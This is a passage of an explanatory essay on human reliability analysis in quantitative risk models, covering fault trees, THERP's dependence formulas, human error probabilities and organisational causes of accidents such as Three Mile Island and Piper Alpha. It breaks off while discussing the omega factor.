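# Human and organisational factors in quantitative risk models: human reliability analysis, its gaps, and its use with AI systems

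## How a quantitative risk model works and where people enter it

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is a method for estimating how often a hazardous system, such as a nuclear reactor or an offshore oil rig, will have a serious accident. There are usually too few past accidents to give a good estimate, so the analyst breaks the accident down into smaller failures that happen often enough to study, such as a pump that does not start or a valve that somebody left shut. The analyst then estimates how likely each failure is and combines the estimates according to how the system works. Some of these failures are human. Human reliability analysis (HRA) is any method that identifies the human failures that matter to the risk model and estimates their probability.

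The nuclear industry has developed PRA furthest, and most of the vocabulary comes from there. Engineers outside the United States tend to say "probabilistic safety assessment", as in the title of the current guide for reactors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), *Development and Application of Level 1 Probabilistic Safety Assessment for Nuclear Power* (2024). A Level 1 calculation stops at damage to the reactor core. Level 2 goes on to the release of radioactive material, and Level 3 to deaths, illness and costs outside the plant.

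### Risk as three questions

The field's usual definition of risk comes from two American engineers. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, described a risk analysis as the answer to three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it does? Each possible accident becomes a triplet of a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and a measure of the damage *x*, and the risk is the whole set:

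R = {(s₁, p₁, x₁), (s₂, p₂, x₂), … , (s_N, p_N, x_N)}

The popular shorthand "risk is probability times consequence" gives the same value to an accident that kills one person every year and an accident that kills a thousand people once in a thousand years, though few people would call them the same risk. Paté-Cornell (2025), a risk analyst at Stanford, contrasts this kind of calculation with qualitative assessment, which generally describes a risk as "small" or as bigger than some other risk.

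Kaplan and Garrick also distinguished frequency from probability, though both are often called "probability". A frequency is the result of repeated trials, and anyone can in principle measure it. A probability, as they use the term, is a degree of belief expressed as a number, which is all an analyst has when there are no trials. Figures for human failure can be either, and the two look the same in the model. An analyst may have counted how often crews miss a step in a simulator, or may have asked an expert how likely a crew is to miss it in an emergency that has never happened.

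Critics had objected that no list of scenarios is complete, so the dangerous one may be one nobody thought of. Kaplan and Garrick accepted this and proposed an extra category, "other", with its own probability. The main evidence for that probability is that nothing in the category has happened yet. This does not seem to have settled the matter, since in a much later conference talk Garrick still said that incompleteness stood out over all other criticisms of quantitative risk analysis.

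### Event trees, fault trees and cut sets

Analysts usually write their scenarios down as an event tree. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Glossary of Risk-Related Terms in Support of Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (2013) gives the example of a parachute jump. If the main parachute opens, the jumper lands safely. If it fails, the tree branches again on whether the reserve parachute opens. If the reserve opens, the jumper is safe, and if it fails too, the jumper dies. Each path through the tree is one scenario. In a PRA, the tree starts from an initiating event, which is a disturbance that knocks the plant out of steady operation and that some system or person has to deal with.

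To show why the reserve parachute might fail, which the event tree does not, the analyst draws a fault tree, with the unwanted event at the top and its possible causes underneath. The reserve may tangle, or it may never deploy because of a broken rip cord or a dead battery in the automatic release. The analyst stops at the level where failure data exist and calls the causes at that level basic events.

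A fault tree combines causes at two kinds of junction. At an OR junction any one cause is enough, and the analyst adds the probabilities. At an AND junction all the causes must occur, and the analyst multiplies them. Kelly and Boring (2009), in *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, a course they taught at the NRC, work through a case in which operators have to isolate a reactor's coolant system from the system that removes leftover heat. The operators fail if they do not restore signal power (0.01), or do not restore control power (0.01), or miss both valves (0.01 for valve 1, 0.5 for valve 2). The valve branch is 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, and the total is 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.005 = 0.025. The exact answer is 0.0248, slightly lower because addition double-counts cases where two things go wrong together.

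Each of the four inputs is a human error probability (HEP), the probability that a person or crew fails at a defined task when it has to be done. Using 0.5 for one valve and 0.01 for the other makes sense, though the jobs are much the same, if an operator who has just missed one valve is quite likely to miss the other. Using 0.01 for both would lower the total only to 0.0201, because the two power failures make up most of it.

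Applying the same idea to a whole plant leads to minimal cut sets. A cut set is any combination of failures that produces the accident, and it is minimal if every failure in it is needed. The NRC glossary gives the example of a plant that loses its outside power supply and its emergency diesel generators, and whose electric cooling pumps also break down. This cut set is not minimal, because the pumps would have stopped without power anyway. The minimal cut set is the loss of outside power and the diesels. In a second example, one pump system fails if any of pumps A, B or C fails, and another fails if D or E fails. About twenty combinations of pump failures disable both systems, but only the six pairs with one pump from each system (A with D, A with E, and so on) are minimal.

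The probability of the accident is then roughly the sum of the probabilities of the minimal cut sets, and a short cut set tends to contribute far more than the long ones. A tutorial from EPRI (2026), the electric power industry's research institute, gives an example with an accident probability of 0.0101, nearly all of it due to a single basic event, A, which is enough on its own to cause the accident. The probability rises to 1 if A is certain and falls to about 0.0001 if A is impossible. Varying another event, C, in the same way moves the result only between 0.0101 and 0.0104, so a more precise estimate of C would not be worth the effort.

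### One accident in a million years

Suppose a plant suffers an upset 0.1 times a year, that is, once in ten years. An automatic system should then shut the plant down, and it fails once in 1,000 demands. If it fails, an operator should shut the plant down by hand, and fails once in 100 attempts. The event tree has three paths:

- The automatic shutdown works: 0.1 × 0.999 = 0.0999 times a year.
- It fails and the operator succeeds: 0.1 × 0.001 × 0.99 = 0.000099 times a year.
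- Both fail: 0.1 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.000001 times a year.

The last path is the accident, once in a million years. A hundred such plants would have one accident in 10,000 years between them.

The result moves in step with the operator's figure:

| Probability that the operator fails | Accidents per year | One accident in |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0000001 | 10 million years |
| 0.01 | 0.000001 | 1 million years |
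| 0.1 | 0.00001 | 100,000 years |
| 0.5 | 0.00005 | 20,000 years |
| 1 | 0.0001 | 10,000 years |

Analysts use the high values in the table to screen tasks. Kelly and Boring recommend starting with a deliberately pessimistic HEP such as 0.5. If the plant's total accident frequency barely changes, the task needs no closer study. Setting the HEP to 1 gives what the NRC calls a bounding analysis, in which the operator gets no credit. For realistic values, Kelly and Boring put ordinary performance between 0.01 and 0.001, exceptionally good performance between 0.0001 and 0.00001, and poor performance at 0.1 or worse. They warn that regulation creates a temptation to set HEPs lower than people can achieve. The worked example shows the reason, since dividing the HEP by ten also divides the accident frequency by ten, with no spending on equipment.

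An HEP also has an error factor, the ratio of its 95th percentile to its median, which measures its uncertainty. With a median of 0.01 and an error factor of 5, the operator's HEP ranges from 0.002 to 0.05, and the accident frequency ranges from once in 5 million years to once in 200,000 years. This 25-fold spread remains even if both equipment figures are exactly right.

The multiplication itself rests on an assumption. Written out properly, the calculation is:

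accident frequency = frequency of upsets × P(automatic shutdown fails) × P(operator fails, *given that the automatic shutdown has failed*)

The analyst can use the operator's ordinary failure probability of 0.01 as the last factor only if the two failures are independent. Suppose that one in ten of the automatic failures comes from a bad sensor, and that the same sensor feeds the operator's display, so the operator sees a healthy plant and does nothing. The probability that the operator fails, given an automatic failure, is then 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.109, and the accident frequency is about eleven times higher, at one in 92,000 years. The automatic system still fails once in 1,000 demands, and an operator with a working display still fails once in 100. The frequency rises because the shared sensor adds a shorter cut set, in which an upset and a bad sensor are enough to cause the accident.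 Even if the sensor caused only one in a hundred of the automatic failures, the accident frequency would roughly double.

When several supposedly separate safeguards fail for one shared reason, engineers call it a common cause failure. Human reliability methods have their own scales for how much one missed task raises the chance of missing the next. Without some correction for this kind of dependence, multiplying many small probabilities as if they were independent can make the estimated risk look almost arbitrarily low.

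### Failures before, at and after the upset

A human failure enters the model as a human failure event, which the NRC defines as a basic event in which a component, system or function fails or is unavailable because someone did the wrong thing or did nothing. This is narrower than "human error" in ordinary speech. Most mistakes at work have no effect or are soon corrected, and the analyst includes only those that nobody corrects and that disable something the plant needs. The NRC's definition of human error also excludes malevolent behaviour such as sabotage.

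Kelly and Boring group human actions by whether they come before, cause, or respond to the initiating event. The worked example includes failures of all three kinds, but only the response failure appears separately, as the operator's 0.01. Failures that cause the upset, such as a technician tripping a breaker during a test, are included in the 0.1 upsets a year. Failures before the upset, such as wiring the automatic shutdown wrongly or forgetting to switch it back on after maintenance, are included in the 0.001.

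Boring and Joe (2014), in *Task Decomposition in Human Reliability Analysis*, take the term "latent error" from the psychologist James Reason. Reason contrasted active errors, whose effects appear almost at once, with latent errors, which lie dormant until they combine with something else. He expected to find active errors mostly among pilots and control room crews, and latent errors among designers, managers, construction workers and maintenance staff.

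Active errors are much easier to find than latent ones. A technician who trips the plant finds out immediately, and the event goes into the records analysts use to estimate how often upsets happen. That may be why the NRC's *Good Practices for Implementing Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)* (2005) has one chapter on human failures before the upset and another on failures in the response, but none on those that cause it. For the response, the analyst can go through the emergency procedure line by line and ask what follows if the crew skips a step, but has no such starting point for a forgotten switch. Boring and Joe trace part of the difficulty to the usual order of work in nuclear PRA, where analysts begin with a hardware failure and then ask whether a person could have triggered it. They would prefer analysts to also start from the tasks people do and look for the errors those tasks make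 likely.

Some evidence suggests that the gap matters. In a review of safety-significant events at American reactors, analysts identified 270 human errors, and latent errors were four times as common as active ones. Kelly and Boring break down 37 such events, in which the common latent errors include design deficiencies (19), inadequate maintenance practices (17) and failure to correct known deficiencies (15). Incorrect operator actions account for seven active errors and three latent ones. But these counts come from events that had already gone wrong, and anyone who looks back far enough from an accident will find a questionable decision. The counts can't be converted into error probabilities, because nobody counted the maintenance jobs and design reviews that went well.

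An analyst who thinks of a latent error can quantify its effect. Suppose a technician services the automatic shutdown once a year and, once in 100 services, leaves it switched off. If nobody notices before the next service, the probability that the system is off when an upset occurs at a random moment is 0.01. This is ten times the equipment's own failure probability, and it raises the plant's accident frequency from one to eleven in a million years. If a test one month after the service exposes the mistake, the probability falls to 0.01 ÷ 12, or about 0.0008, and the accident frequency is 1.8 in a million years. The technician is equally careless in both cases, but the risk also depends on the test date, which is chosen by someone in an office.

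### Two routes from the organisation to the figure

An organisational factor is a feature of the organisation, such as staffing, incentives, maintenance planning or safety culture, that affects how people and equipment perform. It can change the accident frequency through the people at the controls, because a crew that is tired, badly trained or afraid to stop production has a higher HEP than 0.01. It can also change the frequency through the condition of the equipment, when deferred repairs and skipped tests raise the 0.001 and perhaps the 0.1.

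Both routes appear in Boring and Joe's account of the Deepwater Horizon, the drilling rig whose blowout in April 2010 caused the largest oil spill in US history. The rig relied on a blowout preventer, a stack of valves on the wellhead. A month before the accident, the crew moved the drill pipe up and down through one of the preventer's closed rubber seals. Witnesses then saw pieces of rubber in the drilling fluid, and apparently nobody tested the seal afterwards. Managers also knew that one of the preventer's two control units was not fully working. The job was about five weeks behind schedule. Managers at BP, the oil company, decided to use seawater instead of heavy drilling mud to hold the well's pressure, over the objections of the chief driller and others, and workers believed they could lose their jobs for raising safety concerns. Boring and Joe rely partly on news reports for this account,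 especially for the pressure on the workers. One accident can show that both routes exist, but not how much a five-week delay adds to a probability.

A shared organisation also undermines the independence of failures. Suppose 0.001 and 0.01 are the correct industry averages for the two failures, but both failures are 1.8 times as likely as average at the badly managed half of the plants and a fifth as likely as average at the other half. The accident frequency is then 3.24 per million years at a badly managed plant and 0.04 at a well managed one. The industry average is 1.64, and almost 99% of the accidents happen at the badly managed plants. An analyst who uses the two averages and assumes independence gets 1 per million years, which is too low for the badly managed plants and too high for the well managed ones.

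The model includes a number for the operator's slip, and one for the technician's forgotten switch if the analyst thinks of it. It may include none for the schedule, the staffing or the fear of speaking up, although these can change every other number in the calculation. For any risk model that includes people, the questions are which of these influences get a number and how good that number is.

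## The first human error probabilities, 1963 to 1983

The first people to systematically supply figures like the operator's failure probability of 0.01 worked on nuclear weapons. Alan Swain, a psychologist at Sandia, the laboratory that engineers American nuclear weapons, presented an early version of the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP) at a symposium in 1962. *Fifty Years of THERP and Human Reliability Analysis* (Boring, 2012), which draws partly on interviews with Swain, reports that the Sandia group then spent the 1960s collecting error data, mainly to support the reliability of weapons assembly.

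### From weapons to reactors

Swain's colleague L. W. Rook had begun by analysing mistakes on the production line. *A Method for Performing a Human-Factors Reliability Analysis* (Swain, 1963) extended the approach to military crews in the field. The analyst defines the system failure of interest, lists the human operations that bear on it, estimates an error rate for each, works out the effect on the system, and then recommends changes and recalculates. Swain saw nothing basically new in these steps, which were those of an ordinary reliability study with humans in place of hardware.

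In one of Swain's examples, a radio operator reads a five-digit code to a pilot. Swain took his figures from the Data Store, a table of human performance from the American Institute for Research. The table lists a success probability of 0.9992 for a number of that length, 0.9999 for clear print and 0.9994 for type an eighth of an inch high. Multiplying these gives 0.9985 for reading the code correctly. Similar factors give 0.9994 for speaking it correctly, so the operator gets the code wrong about twice in 1,000 transmissions.

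Suppose a colleague now monitors the operator. Studies of factory inspectors had shown that people who check somebody else's work tend to assume it is right, so Swain gave the monitor a 15% chance of missing the error. The probability that the operator errs and the monitor misses it is then 0.002 × 0.15 = 0.0003. That is 75 times the 0.000004 an analyst would get by assuming the two erred independently and squaring 0.002.

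The Data Store's figures look more precise than they are. They came from laboratory experiments, and psychologists often make experimental tasks hard to get enough errors to analyse. The compilers therefore divided the laboratory error rates by about 125. Lengthening the number from two digits to seven has a much smaller effect, raising the error figure from 0.0002 to 0.0009. Swain reported that predictions for some factory assembly and inspection work had been wrong by a factor of three or four at most. He also thought nobody had done nearly enough of this checking.

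In 1969 Swain discussed reactor applications with Jens Rasmussen, a Danish specialist in human reliability. Swain and Henry Guttmann, also of Sandia, were later the human reliability analysts for the Reactor Safety Study of 1975 (WASH-1400), which a later NRC guide describes as the first major application of PRA.

The plants in the study had safety systems that would start automatically, so operators came into the model mainly in two ways. They could disable a system before an accident by leaving a valve in the wrong position or miscalibrating a sensor, and they had to step in if the automatic equipment failed. There were no data on the second kind of task because no crew had yet been through a large loss-of-coolant accident, in which a big pipe breaks and the reactor's cooling water escapes.

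The analysts turned to two military studies. In one, 16% of the critical actions that bomber crews took in emergencies made things worse or did not help. In the other, up to a third of new Army recruits fled their post when they believed that mortar shells were landing closer and closer, although doing their assigned task would have stopped the shelling. From these studies the analysts settled on an average error rate of 0.2 to 0.3 for reactor staff under high stress. They also drew a curve of the error rate after a large pipe break, which fell from 0.9 at five minutes to 0.1 after half an hour and 0.01 after several hours, and returned to normal within seven days.

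In a sample analysis, they applied the curve to a step 20 to 30 minutes into the accident, when the crew has to open a pair of valves so that the cooling pumps can draw on water that has collected in the containment building. Each of the three people in the control room has a 0.1 chance of overlooking the step, which gives 0.001 if they err independently. A falling meter reading should have a 0.9 chance of prompting someone to act, which lowers the probability of failure to 0.0001. An alarm then sounds, and each of the three has a 0.1 chance of failing to respond. This lowers the probability to one in ten million, and the analysts dropped the failure from the model.

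The analysts kept the error of reaching for the wrong switches and gave it a probability of 0.01. The operator would pick the neighbouring pair, which had similar labels, in three out of four such errors. A later step involves the same pair, so the operator would then have a 0.9 chance of noticing the mistake. This gives 0.01 × 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.00075, which the analysts rounded to 0.001. The calculation leaves out the quarter of cases in which the operator picks some other pair. If nobody caught those, they would add 0.0025, more than the estimate itself.

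### Three Mile Island and the handbook

In March 1979 a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and the reactor lost coolant until part of the core melted. Forester, Cooper and colleagues (2009) point out in *An Overview of the Evolution of Human Reliability Analysis* that the valve's indicator light showed only which signal the valve had received. The crew misread the situation, distrusted the instruments that contradicted them, and took actions that seemed sensible but made matters much worse. The Reactor Safety Study had allowed for crews disbelieving their instruments, but only for moments. It modelled operators who were slow, frightened or careless with switches, but was much less useful for analysing a crew that acts deliberately on a mistaken understanding of the plant. The accident also became evidence about the organisations that run plants.

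Swain and Guttmann began writing the handbook for which Swain is best known before the Three Mile Island accident. Swain (1978), in *Summary of Project to Develop Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis*, recorded six months before the accident that they had been working on it for two years. The accident brought the handbook readers. By the time the public draft appeared (Swain and Guttmann, 1980, *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*), the NRC was planning risk assessments at a selection of operating plants. Swain and Guttmann were preparing a workbook for the assessment teams, who would be reliability analysts with no training in human factors.

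Swain and Guttmann were uneasy about naive users of their handbook and expected them to dismiss human errors that mattered. They quote Rasmussen's comparison of the handbook to a surgical manual for a ship's captain, who can do quite a lot with it but sometimes needs a surgeon. The final version appeared in 1983 and added a chapter on diagnosing abnormal events.

### The method step by step

THERP starts with a task analysis. The analyst visits the plant, reads the procedure, talks to the people who do the job, and breaks the job into actions small enough to be listed in the handbook's tables. Suppose an operator must respond to an upset by starting a pump and then opening two valves, either of which lets enough water through. The task fails if the operator forgets the pump or opens neither valve.

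The analyst then arranges the actions in a separate event tree, the HRA event tree, in which the probabilities on later branches depend on what happened earlier. The example has two failure paths, one in which the operator misses the pump and one in which the operator starts it but then misses both valves.

The next step is to assign nominal HEPs. The handbook tabulates them, with uncertainty bounds, for tasks such as reading meters, responding to alarms, turning switches, restoring valves after maintenance and following written procedures. This example uses a nominal HEP of 0.003 for the pump and 0.005 for each valve. These figures, like the rest of the example, are illustrative.

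The analyst adjusts them for performance shaping factors (PSFs), which are conditions such as stress, training and control layout that raise or lower an error probability. The handbook defines four levels of stress, from very low to extremely high, and treats the second as the best for performance, since people with too little to do also make mistakes. If the analyst judges that stress doubles the error probabilities here, the pump's becomes 0.006 and each valve's 0.01. In THERP, the adjusted figure is called the basic HEP.

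### Dependence

The analyst cannot simply multiply 0.01 by 0.01 for the two valves, since the two misses are not independent. The handbook allows for this through five levels of dependence. If N is the probability of failing at the second action when it stands alone, the probability of failing at it after failing at the first is:

| Dependence | Formula | N = 0.01 | N = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 0.01 | 0.001 |
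| Low | (1 + 19N) / 20 | 0.0595 | 0.0510 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N) / 7 | 0.151 | 0.144 |
| High | (1 + N) / 2 | 0.505 | 0.5005 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The formulas can be read as mixtures. Once the first action has failed, the second is certain to fail one time in 20 under low dependence, one time in seven under moderate dependence, and one time in two under high dependence. The rest of the time, the second action has its ordinary error rate.

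However small N is, the probability of error on the second action cannot fall below 1/20 under low dependence, 1/7 under moderate dependence or 1/2 under high dependence. Going from zero to low dependence multiplies this probability by six when N is 0.01, and by 51 when N is 0.001. Cutting N from 0.01 to 0.001 lowers it by only 14% under low dependence and by less than 1% under high dependence. The analyst's effort is therefore better spent on choosing the dependence level than on refining N.

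In the example the same operator works both valves on the same panel within seconds, so high dependence seems right. The second failure path then has a probability of 0.994 × 0.01 × 0.505 = 0.0050. Adding the 0.006 for the pump gives a total of 0.0110.

The last step is to account for recovery, the chance that somebody notices and corrects the error in time. A second operator is watching the flow meter and would miss a low reading one time in 100 when working alone. Both operators have been through the same upset and the second trusts the first, so the analyst assigns moderate dependence, which raises the 0.01 to 0.151. The HEP for the whole task is 0.0110 × 0.151, or about 0.0017. Assuming zero dependence throughout would give an HEP of 0.00006, 27 times lower. Leaving out the stress adjustment would only have halved the result.

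The Reactor Safety Study had used a rougher, four-level scale of dependence, which it called coupling. For "loose" coupling, the analysts took the square root of the product of the probabilities under independence and complete coupling. If each of two valves has a 0.01 chance of being left open after a test, the probability that both are left open is 0.0001 under independence and 0.01 under complete coupling, so loose coupling gives 0.001. The chance of the second error given the first is then 0.1, between the handbook's low and moderate levels. Under this rule, however, that chance keeps falling towards zero as the error rate falls. If the error rate for each valve were 0.0001, the chance of the second error given the first would be only 0.01, compared with 0.05 under the handbook's low dependence.

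The handbook's formulas also change the result of the earlier sample analysis, in which three people had to overlook the same step. If dependence among the three is high, and the meter and the alarm are still treated as independent, the probability rises from one in ten million to about one in 4,000. That is about a third of the 0.00075 for the wrong switch, so the failure would have been worth keeping in the model.

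The analyst must still judge which level of dependence applies. Actions by one person, close together in space and time, tend to go wrong together, while dissimilar actions on different days tend not to. The tables do not specify whether dependence between two colleagues on the same shift is low or high, and this choice changes the result by a factor of eight when N is 0.01.

### Where the numbers came from

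Swain and Guttmann acknowledged that most of the handbook's HEPs were "derived data". They had extrapolated some from performance on related tasks, though the tasks were occasionally only marginally related. Others were their own best judgement, based on experience with complex systems and a background in experimental psychology. They called the reliance on judgement regrettable and hoped a large data bank of observations from nuclear plants would replace it.

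The Reactor Safety Study, which the handbook expanded, drew its human error rates from a mixture of sources. The British and Danish atomic energy authorities and the chemical company ICI supplied figures for operating and maintenance tasks, but most of these were estimates by technical staff. Sandia's own error rates came from producing, maintaining and testing weapons, and the analysts had to decide which reactor tasks were psychologically similar to the weapons work. A few figures had firmer support. In British experience, workers left large manual valves in the wrong position about once in 100 times after non-routine work when only the valve itself showed its position, and the analysts used that figure unchanged.

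Swain and Guttmann made their estimates for the study separately and agreed every time to the nearest power of ten. Their agreement shows that they applied the method consistently, but it cannot show that the numbers are right, since the two worked in the same laboratory with the same sources. The study also used no human error rate below 0.00001, because specialists had seen "the impossible" happen too often. This limit seems wise, but it is also a judgement.

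The high-stress figure rests on especially little evidence. Swain's 1963 monograph already used the 16% from the bomber crews to estimate errors by pilots under fire. That 16% and the mortar experiment supported the 0.2 to 0.3 for reactor crews in 1975, and the 1980 draft based its figure for extreme stress on the same two studies. The three documents agree because they share a source. The flight emergencies included engine failures and burst tyres, which take seconds, whereas a reactor accident can last for hours.

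Even so, the handbook is still in use, partly because nothing as complete has displaced it. Real emergencies are rare, so direct data on them are scarce, while the tables give a figure for almost any step in a control room or maintenance procedure, in a form that fits directly into a fault tree. Risk models can also work with rough figures, because the study's overall results depended on the order of magnitude of an HEP and hardly at all on its exact value. Later methods also reuse parts of THERP. Boring cites a review that found 39 HRA methods, and observes that many newer ones keep the nominal HEP, the adjustment for PSFs and dependence, and the allowance for recovery. SPAR-H, a simplified descendant, has its own version of the dependence table. An NRC training course still includes THERP's tables and exercises.

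### Can a person be a component?

The Reactor Safety Study included human failures in its fault trees just as it did pump and valve failures. This is valid only if a person has a reasonably stable probability of failure for a defined demand, and that probability does not shift when somebody changes another part of the system.

Swain and Guttmann claimed that an analyst can predict a person's reliability within bounds, which may be wide, on tasks for which the person has adequate training. They acknowledged that a human being performs more functions, in more ways and under more conditions, than any other single element of a system, and that the same operator can vary from one moment to the next. Their claim seems fair for routine work. An analyst can count how often technicians leave a valve in the wrong position, and the count probably helps predict how often they will do so next year. The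 factory comparisons, with errors of no more than a factor of four, also concern routine work.

The assumption is much weaker when people have to work out what is happening. A component fails on demand, so the analyst has to know what the demand is. At Three Mile Island the worst actions were ones that no procedure for the real situation called for, and a table of probabilities for omitted steps does not cover them. The handbook does discuss thinking, context and wrong actions, as Boring says in its defence, and later methods built on those passages. But it works best for tasks that the analyst can write out in advance.

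The second condition, that the person's failure probability stays the same when the rest of the system changes, is also doubtful. *Human Reliability Analysis* (Adhikari, Bayley and colleagues, 2009) reviews evidence that people may take less care when equipment is safer, and describes cases in which each member of a team wrongly assumed that another had made a check. In the earlier example, the plant's automatic shutdown fails once in 1,000 demands and its operator fails once in 100. If engineers make the shutdown ten times more reliable, and the operator comes to rely on it and fails ten times as often, the product of the two probabilities is still 0.00001. With the operator's probability fixed at 0.01, the model would show a tenfold improvement. Dependence formulas miss this effect because they cover one failure following another, not people adapting to a safer machine.

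### What the handbook did with management

The handbook does cover organisation. The draft's chapter on PSFs has sections on staffing, working hours, "organizational structure and actions by others", and rewards and recognition, though most run to only a page or two. Another chapter covers administrative control, meaning whether people follow the plant's rules on matters such as checklists and the tagging of out-of-service equipment. The tables include error probabilities for failures of administrative control. The Reactor Safety Study had already estimated that locking a valve, with controlled keys and paperwork, cut the chance of leaving it in the wrong position from 0.01 to 0.0001.

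The other organisational sections had no tables of this kind. An analyst who thought that a plant paid its crews to hurry, or kept them short of sleep, would find reasons for concern in the handbook but would have to guess at a multiplier. Even a good guess would change only the human error probabilities, not the failure rates of the equipment that the same management maintained.

In 1963 Swain cited work on missile systems by David Meister, another human factors specialist. Meister had found that faults from causes other than the operators' own inaccuracy, such as missing equipment, bad procedures, misused staff, skipped maintenance and poor organisation, were almost eight times as numerous as operator errors. Swain concluded that an analysis must either cover these sources of failure or restrict itself to operators and say so clearly.

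## Accidents, organisations and the first models of management, 1979 to 2005

Meister had traced most missile faults to procedures, staffing and organisation, and over the next two decades inquiries into much larger failures found similar causes. Analysts using HRA still estimated how often an operator skips a step. Murphy and Paté-Cornell (1996), in *The SAM Framework*, objected that PRA concentrates on the physical system and does not explicitly link the performance of its components to the organisation that runs them, so the model leaves out the underlying causes of human error.

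Other critics questioned how THERP and similar methods define an error, which is as a departure from the task as the analyst has written it down. In a control room, that usually means the procedure. *Context and human reliability analysis* (Dougherty, 1993) describes an event at Davis-Besse, a reactor in Ohio, where the operators put off a drastic emergency step that the procedure required because they expected to get the ordinary equipment working again first. They got it working, though later than the procedure allowed. The plant's owner afterwards rewrote the procedure to match what the crew had done, and the NRC kept the plant shut for 14 months over the violation. An analyst working from the original procedure would have counted the crew's choice as the failure, though it was the safer course.

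### What the accident inquiries found

The crew at Three Mile Island misread a stuck valve, but the presidential commission that investigated the accident found that other people already knew of the danger. In September 1977 the same kind of valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse, and the operators there had also cut back the emergency cooling water, but their reactor was running at low power and they caught the problem in time. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had built both reactors, urged the company to warn its other customers. The warning had not reached the crew at Three Mile Island when their accident happened, 18 months after the Davis-Besse incident. An analyst could have estimated that crew's HEP accurately without learning that passing on the warning would lower it.

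The first international report on Chernobyl, which an IAEA advisory group published in 1986, put most of the blame on operators who broke rules during a test. In 1992, after learning more and tracing the causes further back, the group shifted much of the blame to the reactor's design and the organisations behind it. The control rods could briefly raise the reactor's power as they went in. The designers knew this, but nobody had properly warned the operators. The group also brought the term "safety culture" into use for the attitudes and arrangements that ensure safety problems get the attention they deserve.

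The space shuttle Challenger broke up in January 1986 after a rubber seal in one of its booster rockets failed in cold weather. The evening before, engineers at the company that made the booster had advised against launching, but their managers overruled them. According to Jones, an engineer at NASA, managers had asserted before Challenger broke up that the chance of a fatal accident was 1 in 100,000. He traces the shuttle's high risk to the Apollo moon programme, when managers ended risk analysis because the estimates were so bad that they might alarm the public. The shuttle's designers then worked without risk analysis. The crew died on two of the shuttle's 135 flights, a rate almost 1,500 times the managers' figure.

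In July 1988, 167 people died on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea. The night shift had started a pump without knowing that the day shift had removed its safety valve for maintenance. Lord Cullen's public inquiry found that workers had routinely ignored parts of the permit system that should have warned the night shift, and that managers had failed to notice. The fire pumps did not start automatically because the practice on board was to switch them to manual when divers were in the water. The restarted pump and the idle fire pumps both resulted from the way the company ran the platform, but an analyst would normally enter them as separate events and multiply their probabilities.

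### Latent failures and normal accidents

James Reason's distinction between active and latent errors offered a theory to explain these findings. Reason compared a system's defences to slices of Swiss cheese, in which each hole is a missing or weakened barrier and an accident happens when the holes line up. The holes can share a cause, although the image suggests that they line up by chance. In an incident at the Paks reactor in Hungary in April 2003, they lined up partly because one rushed schedule had caused several of them. Operators were cleaning fuel in a tank outside the reactor when the cooling water boiled and 30 fuel elements were severely damaged. The tank had too small a pump and no effective alarm, and the staff did not know how little time they would have if the flow dropped, although the safety analysis had shown that the water could boil in nine minutes. *Organizational Contributions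 to Nuclear Power Plant Safety* (Ghosh and Apostolakis, 2005) reports that the design, installation and testing had all been compressed into a few months and that the urgency had weakened the design review.

The sociologist Charles Perrow was more pessimistic. In *Normal Accidents* (1984) he argued that some systems are both complex, meaning their parts interact in ways nobody foresees, and tightly coupled, meaning a disturbance spreads before anyone can stop it. He concluded that serious accidents are a normal property of such systems, and that an extra safety device may add new interactions as well as protection. If Perrow is right, adding management to a PRA cannot fix it, because the dangerous cut sets are ones the analyst has not listed. His argument is hard to test, because almost any system looks complex and tightly coupled after it has failed. The people who tried to model management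 in the 1990s mostly followed Reason, whose latent failures exist before the accident and so can at least be looked for.

The best count of such failures comes from the review of American reactor events with its 270 human errors, which the Idaho National Engineering and Environmental Laboratory carried out for the NRC and published in 2002. Its analysts examined 48 events and found human error among the root causes of 37, at an average of seven errors each. Ghosh and Apostolakis reproduce the breakdown:

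| Where the error arose | Errors | Share that were latent | Share of the 37 events with such an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 72 | 43% | 54% |
| Design and design changes | 70 | 96% | 81% |
| Maintenance | 58 | 92% | 76% |
| Corrective action (fixing known problems) | 33 | 100% | 41% |
| Procedures | 26 | 96% | 38% |
| Management and supervision | 11 | 91% | 30% |

The percentages imply about 219 latent errors and 51 active ones, and 41 of the active errors were in operations. An analyst who studies only the control room therefore sees most of the active errors but only about one in seven of the latent ones. The figures are weaker evidence about management itself. Only 4% of the errors are classed as "management and supervision", yet Ghosh and Apostolakis conclude that latent organisational weaknesses contributed to all the events. Both can be true, because one analyst may class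 a bad procedure as a procedural error and another may class it as a management failure. The measured size of the organisation's contribution therefore depends on how analysts label the errors.

### Is the organisation already in the numbers?

PRA practitioners had a good reply to their critics. A pump's failure rate comes from data on pumps in real plants, which companies maintain well or badly, so the rate already includes the average effect of management. So does an HEP based on observed crews. An analyst who added a further allowance for bad management would count it twice.

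A human error study can have a similar problem. A risk assessment for oil tankers in Prince William Sound, Alaska, started from the common rule that people cause 80% of the risk and equipment 20%. In the National Academies' *Overall Framework of Probabilistic Risk Analysis*, a committee's reviewers warned that a maintenance error could then be counted twice, as a human cause and as the technical failure it leads to. They also thought the 80% figure almost meaningless, because nearly every failure can be traced to a human decision if it is investigated far enough.

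One early proposal, the omega factor, avoids the double counting by splitting the failure rate instead of adding to it:

λ = λ_I + λ_O = λ_I × (1 + ω), where ω = λ_O ÷ λ_I

Here λ_I is the rate of failures inherent in the equipment, λ_O is the rate of failures due to the organisation, and ω is the ratio λ_O/λ_I. Ali Mosleh and a colleague at the University of Maryland proposed the method in 1995. They reviewed ten years of event reports on containment spray pumps, which cool the building around a reactor after an accident, and attributed 75% of the events to organisational causes such as weak procedures or training, which gives ω = 3.

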